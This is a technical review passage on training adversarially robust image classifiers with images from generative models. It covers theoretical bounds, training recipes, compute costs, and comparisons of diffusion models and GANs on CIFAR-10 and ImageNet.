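RobustBench and nearly every paper in this field report accuracy at a fixed budget, which the theorem does not bound. For example, if the generated examples are at −1 and +1, the real ones are at −0.8 and +0.8, and the threshold is at zero, average robustness falls from 1 on the generated examples to 0.8 on the real ones, in line with the theorem. But at a budget of 0.9, robust accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

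The proof does yield a statement about accuracy if we leave a margin. Let $A_\varepsilon$ be the robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$. At most a fraction $\mathrm{cwd}/s$ of the pairs can be more than $s$ apart, so for any margin $s > 0$

$$A_\varepsilon(\mathcal{D}) \;\ge\; A_{\varepsilon+s}(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}) - \frac{\mathrm{cwd}(\mathcal{D},\tilde{\mathcal{D}})}{s}$$

A classifier that withstands attacks larger than the intended one on generated data will withstand the intended attack on most real data. But this is useful only if the distance between the generated and real data distributions is much smaller than the difference in size between the two attacks.

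The assumption about class proportions also matters. Suppose the real and generated examples of each class are identical, at −1 and +1, so the distance between the distributions is zero. If the classifier's threshold is at 0.5, the average robustness is 1 with equal classes, but 0.6 if the generator makes positive examples 90% of the time. In practice, this mismatch is easy to avoid by sampling the same number of images for each class, as Gowal and colleagues did for CIFAR-10.

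Looseness in pixel space is harder to avoid because the theorem covers every classifier. Suppose a generator is perfect except that it makes every image brighter by ten of the 256 levels. Ignoring values already near the maximum, the ℓ2 distance between its distribution and the real one is about 2.2, over four times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A classifier trained on the brighter images would probably be nearly as robust on ordinary ones, but the theorem must also hold for classifiers that are especially sensitive to brightness.

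The distance between the real and generated distributions is also hard to measure. Sehwag and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 images from a diffusion model lie on average 9.34 from the nearest real image in pixel space, and that for six GANs the average ranges from 8.96 to 10.10. These numbers are a poor measure of the distance between the distributions, because 50,000 photographs are spread so thinly through image space that even a new photograph would be far from its nearest neighbour. The researchers therefore estimate closeness with a substitute called ARC, which is based on how well a network can tell real images from generated ones when an attacker may perturb both.

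### A distance that controls accuracy

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, use a different distance, total variation, to study accuracy without an attacker. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Misclassifying an image is an event, so a classifier's error rates on real and generated data differ by at most the total variation distance. The same bound applies to robust accuracy at any fixed attack budget, because it is also an event that some attack within the budget fools the classifier on an image.

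Total variation, however, ignores how far apart the examples are. In the one-dimensional example, the real and generated points never coincide, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. It would still be 1 if the generated points sat at −0.999 and +0.999. For generated images, the distance is nearly as large. Sehwag and colleagues trained a network that told diffusion images from real CIFAR-10 images with 98.3% accuracy, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.97. The bound would then allow accuracy to fall by at least about 97 percentage points, so it is of no practical use.

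Kua and Song use their bound to interpret trends and accept that it cannot predict the size of a gain. They trained four generators on each of six image datasets. For each generator, they used the largest gap between a classifier's error on real test images and its error on generated ones to estimate a lower bound on the total variation distance. On five of the datasets, generators with larger gaps tended to improve accuracy less. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the VAE had the largest gap and its images helped least. These results fit the idea that closeness to the real distribution matters, but with only four generators per dataset they are suggestive at best.

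The evidence for robust accuracy is more direct. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on a million generated images with no real ones, then attacked them on unseen images from the same generator and on the CIFAR-10 test set. With a diffusion model, robust accuracy was 58.43% on real images, 5.74 points lower than on generated ones. With BigGAN, an early large-scale GAN, it was 43.34% on real images, 51.61 points lower than on generated ones. The BigGAN network was about 95% accurate under attack on its own generator's images, possibly because they are not very diverse and so are easy to classify. Networks trained only on the real images averaged 54.44%, so training on diffusion images alone gave better results than training on real images despite the shift, while training on BigGAN images alone gave worse results.

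### Conditions for an imperfect generator

A distance bound suggests that every imperfection in the generator has a price. Gowal and colleagues had to explain why blurry samples from a fitted Gaussian, which are far from real photographs, could improve robustness at all. They call an image realistic if the true distribution can produce it, and they assume that no two realistic images with different labels lie within the perturbation budget of each other. Then they state four conditions:

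1. Accurate labels: the classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels is right about every realistic image.
2. Matching distribution: the generator produces realistic images with the same probabilities as the true distribution.
3. No accidental adversarial examples: the generator never produces an image that lies within the budget of a realistic one but gets a different label from the labelling classifier.
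4. Coverage: every region of realistic images has some chance of appearing among the generated samples.

The first proposition covers classifiers of limited capacity. If the labels are accurate and the generated distribution matches the true one, training on generated data produces a classifier as robust as training on the true distribution would. This is almost true by definition, since the two training problems are then the same.

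The second proposition is for classifiers of unlimited capacity. It assumes that the generated data contain no accidental adversarial examples and cover every realistic image with the correct label, rather than that their distribution matches the real one. Because no labels conflict within the budget, a flexible enough classifier can reach zero robust error on the generated data. Because of the coverage, its error on real data must then also be zero. Most of the generator's output can be unrealistic, provided that it sometimes produces realistic images.

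A classifier's capacity matters when the generator also produces unrealistic examples. In the one-dimensional example, real negatives sit at −1 and real positives at +1. Suppose the generator puts 1% of each class in the right place, the remaining negatives at 3 and the remaining positives at 5. A classifier with a single threshold does best on this data by placing it near 4, where it misclassifies only 0.5% of the generated examples but half of the real ones. A classifier with thresholds at 0, 2 and 4 gets everything right, and every example is a distance of 1 from the nearest threshold. The generated data cover the real data in both cases, but that is enough only for the classifier with three thresholds, because a single threshold does best where it separates most of the generated examples.

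An earlier version of the argument, in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), was headed "Randomness is Enough" and required labels to be "accurate enough" and real images to appear "with enough frequency". Gowal and colleagues later changed the heading to "Randomness might be enough" and made the conditions more exact, but the earlier, looser wording is arguably closer to what their experiments show.

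### Breaking the conditions

Gowal and colleagues tested what happens when the conditions are not met, using networks ranging from a ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, to a WRN-70-16, with about 267 million.

To violate the condition on labels, they labelled a million diffusion images with classifiers whose clean accuracy ranged from about 36% to 96%. Robust accuracy fell as the labels became less accurate, but there was no sudden drop. With labels from the 74.47% accurate classifier, the medium-sized network reached 58.15% robust accuracy and the largest reached 59.83%. Both beat the best earlier result without extra real data, 57.14%, which came from a network as large as their largest. They did not test accidental adversarial examples separately because, they argue, these do the same harm as wrong labels. They also consider such examples rare, because even strong attacks that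 can only query a network need thousands of attempts to find one.

The condition on distributions is hard to test with photographs because their true distribution is unknown. The researchers therefore treated the distribution of BigGAN images as the real one. They trained networks on mixtures of BigGAN images and blurry Gaussian samples, then tested them on 10,000 unseen BigGAN images. When all the training images came from BigGAN, networks of every size came close to perfect robust accuracy, so capacity mattered little. This task is much easier than the same task with photographs, so the trend in accuracy is more informative than the absolute values.

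The coverage experiment kept the Gaussian samples at 99% of the training data, took the remaining 1% from BigGAN, and varied how many of the ten classes that 1% included. Robust accuracy on BigGAN images improved as more classes were included, especially for larger networks. With all ten classes, the WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points ahead of the ResNet-18. The training distribution was still badly wrong, so the large network must have been better at learning from the few good images among the many bad ones, as the theory predicts.

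But this experiment also exposes a weakness in the coverage condition. A fitted Gaussian gives every region of image space nonzero probability, so it satisfies the condition before any BigGAN images are added. Yet the chance of drawing anything like a real image from it is so small that it would never happen in a million samples. Since adding actual coverage of each class improved robustness, robustness must depend on how often realistic images appear in a finite training set, and the proposition doesn't specify how often is enough.

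### How much does an imperfect generator cost?

Under both theories, a perfect generator with perfect labels would be as good as unlimited real data. The theories give different results for the example with thresholds at 0, 2 and 4. Nearly all the generated examples are 4 away from the real ones, so the conditional Wasserstein distance is 3.96. Sehwag and colleagues' bound therefore allows a complete loss of robustness, but the actual loss is zero. Their theorem is still correct, but it gives a worst case over all classifiers, so it cannot reflect how a flexible classifier behaves when trained on bad data.

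The same example shows that their measure, average robustness, can favor a less accurate classifier. The single-threshold classifier is wrong on half the real data but has an average robustness of 2.5, because the negatives are 5 away from its threshold and the misclassified positives count as zero. The three-threshold classifier gets everything right but scores only 1.

The effect of wrong labels favours the distance bound over Gowal and colleagues' propositions, which strictly apply only if the labeller makes no mistakes. In the distance bound, a mislabelled image just has to move further, to the other class. In the example with generated points at −0.8 and +0.8, mislabelling 5% of them raises the distance from 0.2 to 0.28. In the experiments, the damage was similarly gradual, and mediocre labels were still quite usable.

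Closeness to the real data seems the better guide for choosing a generator at present. The Gaussian's images helped less than the diffusion model's, so current networks are not large enough to be unaffected by bad samples. The coverage argument is more useful for explaining why poor samples can help at all, and it gives a reason to expect larger classifiers to be less sensitive to the generator's faults.

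## How are generated samples built into adversarial training?

A training run with generated data goes through six stages:

1. Train a generator on the training set, or download one that somebody else has trained on it.
2. Sample a large number of images and store them.
3. Label each image, unless the generator produced it for a requested class.
4. Filter the images, if some seem more useful than others.
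5. Mix real and generated images in a fixed proportion in every training batch.
6. Train the classifier on attacked versions of all the images in the batch.

Gowal and colleagues note that one could also sample new images during training, but that storing them in advance is more efficient. The stored set is finite but can be thousands of times larger than the training set.

If the generator was trained on photographs outside the classifier's training set, the classifier may benefit from those photographs as well as from the learned distribution. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 images from 200 of ImageNet's classes, Gowal and colleagues sampled the extra images from a diffusion model trained on all of ImageNet. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, and also trained a generator on Tiny ImageNet alone. For CIFAR-10,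 both groups used generators trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

### One loss for real and generated images

The classifier minimises a weighted sum of two adversarial losses:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\sim\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\tilde x+\delta,\tilde y)\Big]$$

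Here $\tilde x$ is a generated image and $\tilde y$ is its label. The mixing factor $\alpha$ is the weight on real data, so $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary adversarial training and $\alpha=0$ uses only generated images. The attacker has the same perturbation budget $S$ for real and generated images, and a perturbed image keeps its original label.

Gowal and colleagues apply the weight $\alpha$ by making it the share of real images in each batch, so a batch of 1,000 images with $\alpha=0.3$ contains 300 real ones. Sehwag and colleagues, who write $\gamma$ for $\alpha$, instead use equal numbers of real and generated images and multiply the two losses by 0.4 and 0.6. The expected loss for a given $\alpha$ is the same either way, but Sehwag and colleagues double the training time per epoch because they add a generated image for every real one. Wang and colleagues replace real images with generated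 ones and keep the batch size fixed, so an epoch takes no longer than it would without generated data.

### Labels from the generator or from a classifier

A class-conditional generator can still produce a wrongly labelled image, for example a "cat" that looks more like a dog. With pseudo-labels, the mistakes come from the labelling classifier. It will probably confuse the same classes on generated images as on photographs, and it has to choose a class even when an image shows nothing recognisable.

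The classifier's mistakes are a bigger problem on some datasets than on others. The network that Wang and colleagues used for pseudo-labels correctly classified 96.15% of CIFAR-10 test images, but only 80.47% of CIFAR-100 test images. Sehwag and colleagues used a stronger labeller for CIFAR-10, with 99.0% test accuracy. These figures are for photographs, and the labellers may be more or less accurate on generated images.

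Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, using a million generated images for each. Class-conditional images gave 91.12% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, while unconditional images with pseudo-labels gave 89.76% and 62.45%. The 0.90-point difference in robust accuracy is well beyond run-to-run variation, since five repeats of the class-conditional run had a standard deviation of 0.12 points.

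But the class-conditional images were also slightly more realistic, with an FID of 1.82 compared with 1.96, so better labels may not be the whole reason. In another run, they halved the number of sampling steps, which raised the FID of the class-conditional images to 2.48, worse than that of the unconditional images. The classifier trained on them still reached 90.96% clean and 62.81% robust accuracy. So conditioning on the class seems to help in a way that FID does not measure, plausibly by making the labels more reliable.

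### How much real data to keep

Sehwag and colleagues chose their weight of 0.4 after trying ten values on a ResNet-18, where it gave the highest clean and robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues got their best results with 0.3 when using a million generated images.

The value of $\alpha$ affects how often the classifier trains on each image. Wang and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images, however many generated ones are available. Over 400 epochs with $\alpha=0.3$ and a million generated images, each real image appears about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times. With $\alpha=0.8$, the counts would be 320 and 4. A high $\alpha$ therefore makes it easier for the classifier to memorise the real images, while a low one exposes it to more of the generator's faults.

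The best share of real data should therefore be lower for a better generator, and Gowal and colleagues did find different optima when they swept this share for each of their generators. The blurry Gaussian samples worked best with 80% real data, whereas the diffusion model's images alone worked better than the real training set. The settings that Wang and colleagues used on Tiny ImageNet follow the same pattern, with 40% real data for the generator trained on Tiny ImageNet alone and 20% for the one trained on all of ImageNet.

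The exact value matters little near the optimum. Wang and colleagues found that, with five million generated images, 0.2 was better than 0.3 in each of three training schedules, but only by 0.05 to 0.20 points of robust accuracy, which is about as much as results vary between repeated runs.

### Choosing among the samples

Generating images is much easier than photographing them, so one can generate more than necessary and keep the best. The simplest filter uses a classifier's confidence. To get a million images for CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues generated five million, scored them with a normally trained network, and kept the highest-scoring fifth of each class. This should remove many images that don't match their labels.

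A confidence filter may discard hard but useful images along with the mislabelled ones, because the images a classifier labels confidently are usually easy. When Wang and colleagues added more generated images, their classifiers' accuracy fell on the training data but rose on the test data. They concluded that some of the generated images are hard to classify robustly and that these images help the classifier.

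They did not filter sets larger than a million images. With the same number of updates and the same share of real data, training on five million unfiltered images gave 64.05% robust accuracy, compared with 63.35% for one million filtered images. Keeping all the images therefore worked better than discarding four out of five, although a filtered million might still be better than a random million.

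Sehwag and colleagues instead select images for their closeness to real data. They use a discriminator trained under attack, like the ones behind ARC. Let $\sigma(x)$ be its estimate of the probability that $x$ is generated. The synthetic score is the lowest value that the attacker can reach:

$$s(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\sigma(x+\delta)$$

A low score means a tiny change can make the image pass as real. The attacker's changes are limited to 0.25/255, a quarter of one colour level. Without an attacker, the discriminator recognises nearly all generated images as fake, so its output would be of little use for ranking them.

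To test the score, they sorted six million diffusion images by score into ten equal groups and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the real images. The groups with the lowest scores gave the highest robust accuracy, up to 4 points above the group with the highest scores.

The gain from actually selecting images was much smaller. Sehwag and colleagues compared the 10 million lowest-scoring images out of 15 million with 10 million chosen at random:

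| Network | Threat model | Random | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 55.6% | 55.7% |
| WRN-34-10 | ℓ∞ | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| WRN-34-10 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 77.8% |

The average gain is 0.2 points for ℓ∞ and about 0.5 for ℓ2. (The paper's main text gives averages of 0.5 and 0.2 but labels both ℓ∞, apparently by mistake.) The gain is small partly because the selection removed only the worst third of the images. Keeping the best tenth might help more, but ending up with 10 million images would have required generating 100 million, which would have taken more than three months at the paper's speed of 23.8 hours per million.

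Another approach is to generate images only where the classifier needs them. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) tested this in non-adversarial training and found that augmenting only the 30–40% of examples that a network had not learned early on worked better than augmenting all of them. It isn't clear that this carries over to adversarial training, where the network is short of data for a different reason.

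Selecting generated images for realism also risks favoring ones that closely resemble the test set. Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate in *Rethinking RobustBench* whether this similarity inflates the scores of classifiers trained on very large generated sets.

### The TRADES loss

Gowal and colleagues write their objective with the ordinary adversarial loss, but in their experiments they use a variant called TRADES, as do Wang and colleagues. It splits the loss for each image into two parts:

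$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to $x$. The first term is the cross-entropy on the unmodified image, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence an attacker can create between the network's outputs before and after the perturbation, which is small when the outputs change little under attack. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

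Suppose there are two classes, the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, and the worst attack lowers this to 0.6. The cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.11$ and the divergence is about 0.23. With $\beta=5$, the total loss is about 1.24, and over 90% of it comes from the divergence term. The network is already accurate on this image, so training mostly makes its prediction more stable under attack.

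Only the first term of the TRADES loss contains the label. This should make TRADES fairly tolerant of wrong pseudo-labels, because the network still learns from a mislabelled image to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The labels still matter, because the network's answer may be stable but wrong.

Without generated data, a larger $\beta$ usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. With a million generated images, Wang and colleagues found that clean accuracy still fell steadily, from 92.46% at $\beta=2$ to 90.25% at $\beta=8$, but robust accuracy peaked at $\beta=5$. Robust accuracy was within about 0.3 points of that peak for every value from 3 to 8, so a smaller $\beta$ can improve clean accuracy with little loss of robustness.

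### The recipe of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues used the elucidating diffusion model (EDM) as their generator. EDM refines the diffusion model that Ho, Jain and Abbeel introduced. It needs only 20 sampling steps, each requiring about as much computation as two steps of a simpler sampler. More steps did not improve the images or the classifier, but using only five reduced robust accuracy to 57.78%. The main results used between 1 million and 50 million images.

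Training uses the usual ten-step PGD attack. The classifier is either WRN-28-10, with 36 million parameters, or the much larger WRN-70-16. Label smoothing moves a tenth of the target probability away from the given label and spreads it over the classes. Smoothing added about half a percentage point of robust accuracy.

They also use weight averaging. Alongside the parameters $\theta$ that training updates, they keep a running average

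$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.995\,\bar\theta + 0.005\,\theta$$

and use the averaged network as the final classifier. If the average is updated at every training step, it covers roughly the last 200 steps, which smooths out some of the randomness in individual batches.

With enough generated images, other methods of reducing overfitting became unnecessary. Padding, cropping and flipping the images worked as well as five more elaborate kinds of augmentation, including one designed for adversarial training. Early stopping also made almost no difference. Without generated images, robust accuracy fell by 9.08 points between its best epoch and the last of 400. It fell by 5.43 points with 100,000 generated images and did not fall with 500,000.

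Generated data makes much longer training worthwhile. Without it, a WRN-28-10 reached its best robust accuracy at epoch 86 of 400, and a schedule of 800 epochs gave a slightly worse result. With 20 million generated images, accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 67.31% after 2,400, though the last 400 epochs added only 0.09 points. With five million generated images, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 also raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points, whereas earlier work without generated data had found 128 to be best.

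### What a run costs

Wang and colleagues trained their best WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images, or 100 million images, counting repeats. Since 20% of these were real, training used each of the 50,000 real images about 400 times and each of the 50 million generated ones 1.6 times on average. Ten attack steps and one training step per image add up to about 1.1 billion forward and backward passes.

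They also report how long sampling and training take, which lets us estimate the GPU-hours each requires. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of their A100 graphics processors.

| | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated images | 20 million | 50 million |
| Epochs | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Images processed | 120 million | 100 million |
| Sampling | about 175 GPU-hours | about 440 GPU-hours |
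| Adversarial training | about 550 GPU-hours | about 2,650 GPU-hours |

Sampling accounts for about a quarter of the total for the smaller network and a seventh for the larger one. These estimates exclude training the generator, but both that training and the sampling need to be done only once. After someone publishes the images, others can train on them without repeating either step. Sehwag and colleagues, for example, took 6 million of their 15 million images from an earlier project.

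Adversarial training has to be repeated for every new classifier. An epoch takes no longer with generated data, but the schedules have many more epochs. The smaller network trained for 2,400 epochs, about 28 times as many as it could use without generated data before its robustness declined. Some of the improvement that researchers attribute to generated images therefore also depends on much longer training, even if the extra epochs would be wasted without the images.

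Wang and colleagues themselves call it inefficient to need millions of generated images for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for a better allocation of resources. They fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training, which relate robustness to network size, dataset size and the quality of the generated images, and found inefficiencies in earlier recipes.

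### Oscillating loss on ImageNet

The computation needed to generate samples grows quickly with larger datasets. Sehwag and colleagues generated 200 images for every real one in CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet they generated only 400,000, about a third of the number of real images. Generating 100,000 ImageNet samples took 26.1 hours, even at a reduced size of 64 × 64 pixels. Matching the CIFAR-10 ratio would have required 240 million images and about seven years on the same hardware.

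In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) scaled up both the generated data and the network on ImageNet. They report 71.54% robust accuracy, but the loss oscillated during training, which led to the kind of overfitting that generated data had eliminated on CIFAR-10. They propose strategies to reduce the oscillation. Their result suggests that a large supply of generated images does not guarantee stable training at this scale.

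Adversarial training can oscillate even without generated data. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) trains a network with a single hidden layer to separate two concentric circles, and the network's robustness fluctuates visibly over 50 epochs. To address this, the paper proposes interpolating between parameters from different points in training, which is similar to weight averaging.

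The step size of the training algorithm is one possible cause. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is approximately $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum and $\lambda$ is the curvature. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)w$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it on the other side, so the loss rises.

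*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) tracked the sharpness, the largest such curvature, during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The loss fell almost steadily while the sharpness increased. Once the sharpness began to oscillate, the loss did too, but it kept falling over longer periods. This behavior is milder than what Wu and colleagues saw on ImageNet, where the oscillation ended in overfitting, so the two may have different causes.

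## Which generative models help most?

In 2021, Gowal and colleagues and Sehwag and colleagues each compared several generators on CIFAR-10 by training classifiers on their images. Both got the most robust classifier from DDPM, the diffusion model of Ho, Jain and Abbeel. The two groups disagreed about whether images from StyleGAN, the best GAN in both comparisons, improve robustness. FID, the usual score of image quality, did not rank the generators in order of classifier robustness in either comparison. Diffusion models have improved since then, and so have the classifiers trained on their images, but it is unclear how much of the classifiers' improvement comes from image quality.

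### Two comparisons on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues drew a million images from each of five generators: the blurry Gaussian, BigGAN, DDPM, StyleGAN2 (a newer GAN) and VDVAE (a variational autoencoder with many layers of hidden codes). For each generator, they trained a WRN-28-10 on real and generated images mixed in several proportions and reported the best result. The gains below are relative to the 54.44% that the same network averaged without generated images.

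| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 117.62 | 55.37% | 0.93 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% | 1.07 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% | 1.55 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% | 3.73 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% | 6.29 |

Only StyleGAN2 and DDPM clearly help more than the others. Results for the other three are within 0.62 points of each other, and repeated baseline runs had a spread of 0.39 points, so their order could be due to chance. BigGAN makes recognisable pictures and the Gaussian makes coloured blurs, but classifiers trained with them were almost equally robust.

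For each of seven generators, Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a million generated images and no real ones, then attacked it on the real test set. Four generators were class-conditional, so their images already had labels. The other three were unconditional, so a highly accurate classifier labelled their images.

| Generator | Source of labels | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
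| DDPM | classifier | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | generator | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | classifier | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | classifier | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | generator | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | generator | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | generator | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

All of these except DDPM are GANs. Training on the 50,000 real images gave 48.7%, so DDPM was the only generator whose images worked better than the real ones. The results span 20.7 points, compared with 5.4 in the other study, probably because there were no real images to make up for a generator's faults.

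DDPM's advantage was much smaller on other datasets. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, Sehwag and colleagues got 63.4% with DDPM and 63.1% with the GAN StyleFormer, compared with 60.2% without generated images. On ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, they got 28.4% with DDPM, 28.2% with BigGAN and 28.1% with neither. Although the ImageNet comparison used 400,000 images from DDPM and a million from BigGAN, it gives little reason to prefer either generator. The evidence that diffusion models are much better than GANs therefore comes mainly from CIFAR-10 in these two studies, and from a single diffusion model.

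### Conflicting results for StyleGAN

When Sehwag and colleagues mixed StyleGAN's images with real ones, robust accuracy fell from 53.1% to 52.5%. Gowal and colleagues found that it rose by 3.73 points with StyleGAN2. The 0.6-point fall could easily be noise, but the difference between the two results probably isn't.

The two groups may have used different generators. They cite different papers for StyleGAN, and the FIDs they report are 2.92 and 2.57.

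The two groups also labelled their images differently. Sehwag and colleagues used the class they had requested from StyleGAN, while Gowal and colleagues' method uses pseudo-labels from a classifier. Either kind of label can be wrong more often than expected. When Sehwag and colleagues labelled DDPM images with three classifiers, each at least 98.5% accurate on real test images, the classifiers disagreed on up to 10% of them. Some of those images were hard even for a person to label.

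The proportion of real data could also matter. Sehwag and colleagues used the weight they had chosen for DDPM, whereas Gowal and colleagues tuned the proportion for each generator.

Finally, the two groups used different classifiers and training schedules. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs in batches of 1,024 and averaged its weights. Sehwag and colleagues' figures match their results for a WRN-34-10, a somewhat larger network trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128. Neither group varied these factors one at a time with StyleGAN images, so we don't know which explains the disagreement.

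### Why FID gets the order wrong

Because FID fits a Gaussian to each set of features, it compares only their means and covariances. For a single feature with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the score is

$$(m_1-m_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2$$

Suppose a feature is always −1 or +1 in real images, with equal probability, and follows a standard normal distribution in generated ones. Both distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the score is a perfect 0, even though the generated feature almost never takes a value that occurs in real images.

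FID also doesn't penalise copying. A generator that returned its own training images would score almost perfectly but add nothing to the training set. Mixup comes close to copying, since it only blends pairs of training images. Gowal and colleagues measured an FID of 7.71 for mixup, much better than BigGAN's 13.78, even though mixup has done little for adversarial training. FID also ignores labels, so a generator that mislabelled every image could still have an excellent score.

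In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, ranking the models by FID gave the right order except that it put StyleGAN2 ahead of DDPM. FID was much less accurate on Sehwag and colleagues' seven generators, where its ranks were off by 1.7 places on average, compared with about 2.3 for a random order. The Inception Score, which is higher for images that are varied and easy for a recognition network to classify, was no more accurate.

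FID normally uses features from a network trained on ImageNet. To test whether these features caused its ranking errors, Sehwag and colleagues recomputed FID with features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, and DDPM dropped from second place to fourth. By the same measure as before, the new ranking is off by about 2.6 places, slightly worse than a random order.

Much of FID's failure comes from comparing generators whose labels came from different sources. FID ranks the four class-conditional generators correctly except for NDA and DiffBigGAN, whose classifiers were only one point apart, and the three unconditional ones except for WGAN-ALP and E2GAN. WGAN-ALP and E2GAN have far worse FIDs than DiffCrBigGAN and DiffBigGAN, yet their images gave robust accuracies 6 to 11 points higher. Perhaps the accurate classifier that labelled their images helped, or perhaps the BigGAN variants produced too little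 variety; the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

### Nearest neighbours

Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each generator and repeated the nearest-neighbour test they had applied to mixup. The test measures complementarity, their term for whether new images add something to the training set. If a generator's distribution matched the real one, about a third of the nearest neighbours would come from the training images, a third from the test images and a third from the other generated images. Too many from the training set would suggest that the generator had copied training images, while too many from the generated images would mean that these were far from real ones or too similar to each other.

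They also measured coverage, the share of real images that are the nearest neighbour of at least one generated image.

| Generator | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is generated | Test images covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% |
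| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% |

Coverage of 100% is unrealistic because several generated images often share a neighbour. Matching each of 10,000 generated images to a random one of 10,000 real images would cover about 63% of the real images.

Both measures rank all five generators in the same order as the robust accuracy of the classifiers trained on their images, including DDPM ahead of StyleGAN2. They predict the size of the gain less well. BigGAN scores far better than the Gaussian on both measures, but robust accuracy was only 0.62 points higher with its images. StyleGAN2 and DDPM score nearly the same on both, but their classifiers differ by 2.56 points.

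Gowal and colleagues thought StyleGAN2 might have slightly memorised its training set, because its images had more neighbours in that set than in the test set. The difference is only 91 images out of 10,000, which could be chance. Coverage gives a somewhat clearer sign of memorisation. StyleGAN2's images covered 50.16% of the sampled training images but 48.29% of the test images, while DDPM's coverage of the two sets was almost identical. Gowal and colleagues warn that distance in feature space is an inaccurate measure, although they reached similar conclusions using a second feature space.

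### ARC

ARC is Sehwag and colleagues' substitute for the conditional Wasserstein distance, and they derive it from a simpler task.

A discriminator $\sigma$ receives either a real or a generated image, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. Before it does, an attacker may change the image by up to $\varepsilon$. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the real distribution and $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ for the generated one. The discriminator's robust accuracy is

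$$R_\varepsilon(\sigma)=\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma(x')=\text{real for all }x'\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim\tilde{\mathcal{D}}}\big[\sigma(x')=\text{generated for all }x'\big]$$

where $x'$ ranges over every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. With no attacker, even a four-layer network got at least 94.6% of images right for every generator, so ordinary accuracy does little to separate good generators from bad ones. As the budget grows, accuracy falls towards 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. It falls faster if the two distributions are close, because smaller changes are enough to make their images look alike. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line:

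$$\mathrm{ARC}(\mathcal{D},\tilde{\mathcal{D}})=\int_0^\infty\Big(\max_\sigma R_\varepsilon(\sigma)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

The paper's formula has a minimum over discriminators instead of this maximum, but the text describes the best discriminator, so the formula should have a maximum. A minimum would select a discriminator that is always wrong, making the area negative and infinite.

Sehwag and colleagues prove that the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC. Pair each real image with a generated one of the same class, in the way that makes the average distance smallest. If two partners are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint between them. The discriminator then receives the same input in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. It can therefore beat guessing only on pairs that are further apart:

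$$\max_\sigma R_\varepsilon(\sigma)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac12\Pr\big[d(x,\tilde x)>2\varepsilon\big]$$

Integrating the right-hand side over $\varepsilon$ gives a quarter of the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance between partners. One factor of ½ is the coefficient in front, and the other arises because the attacker can move both images.

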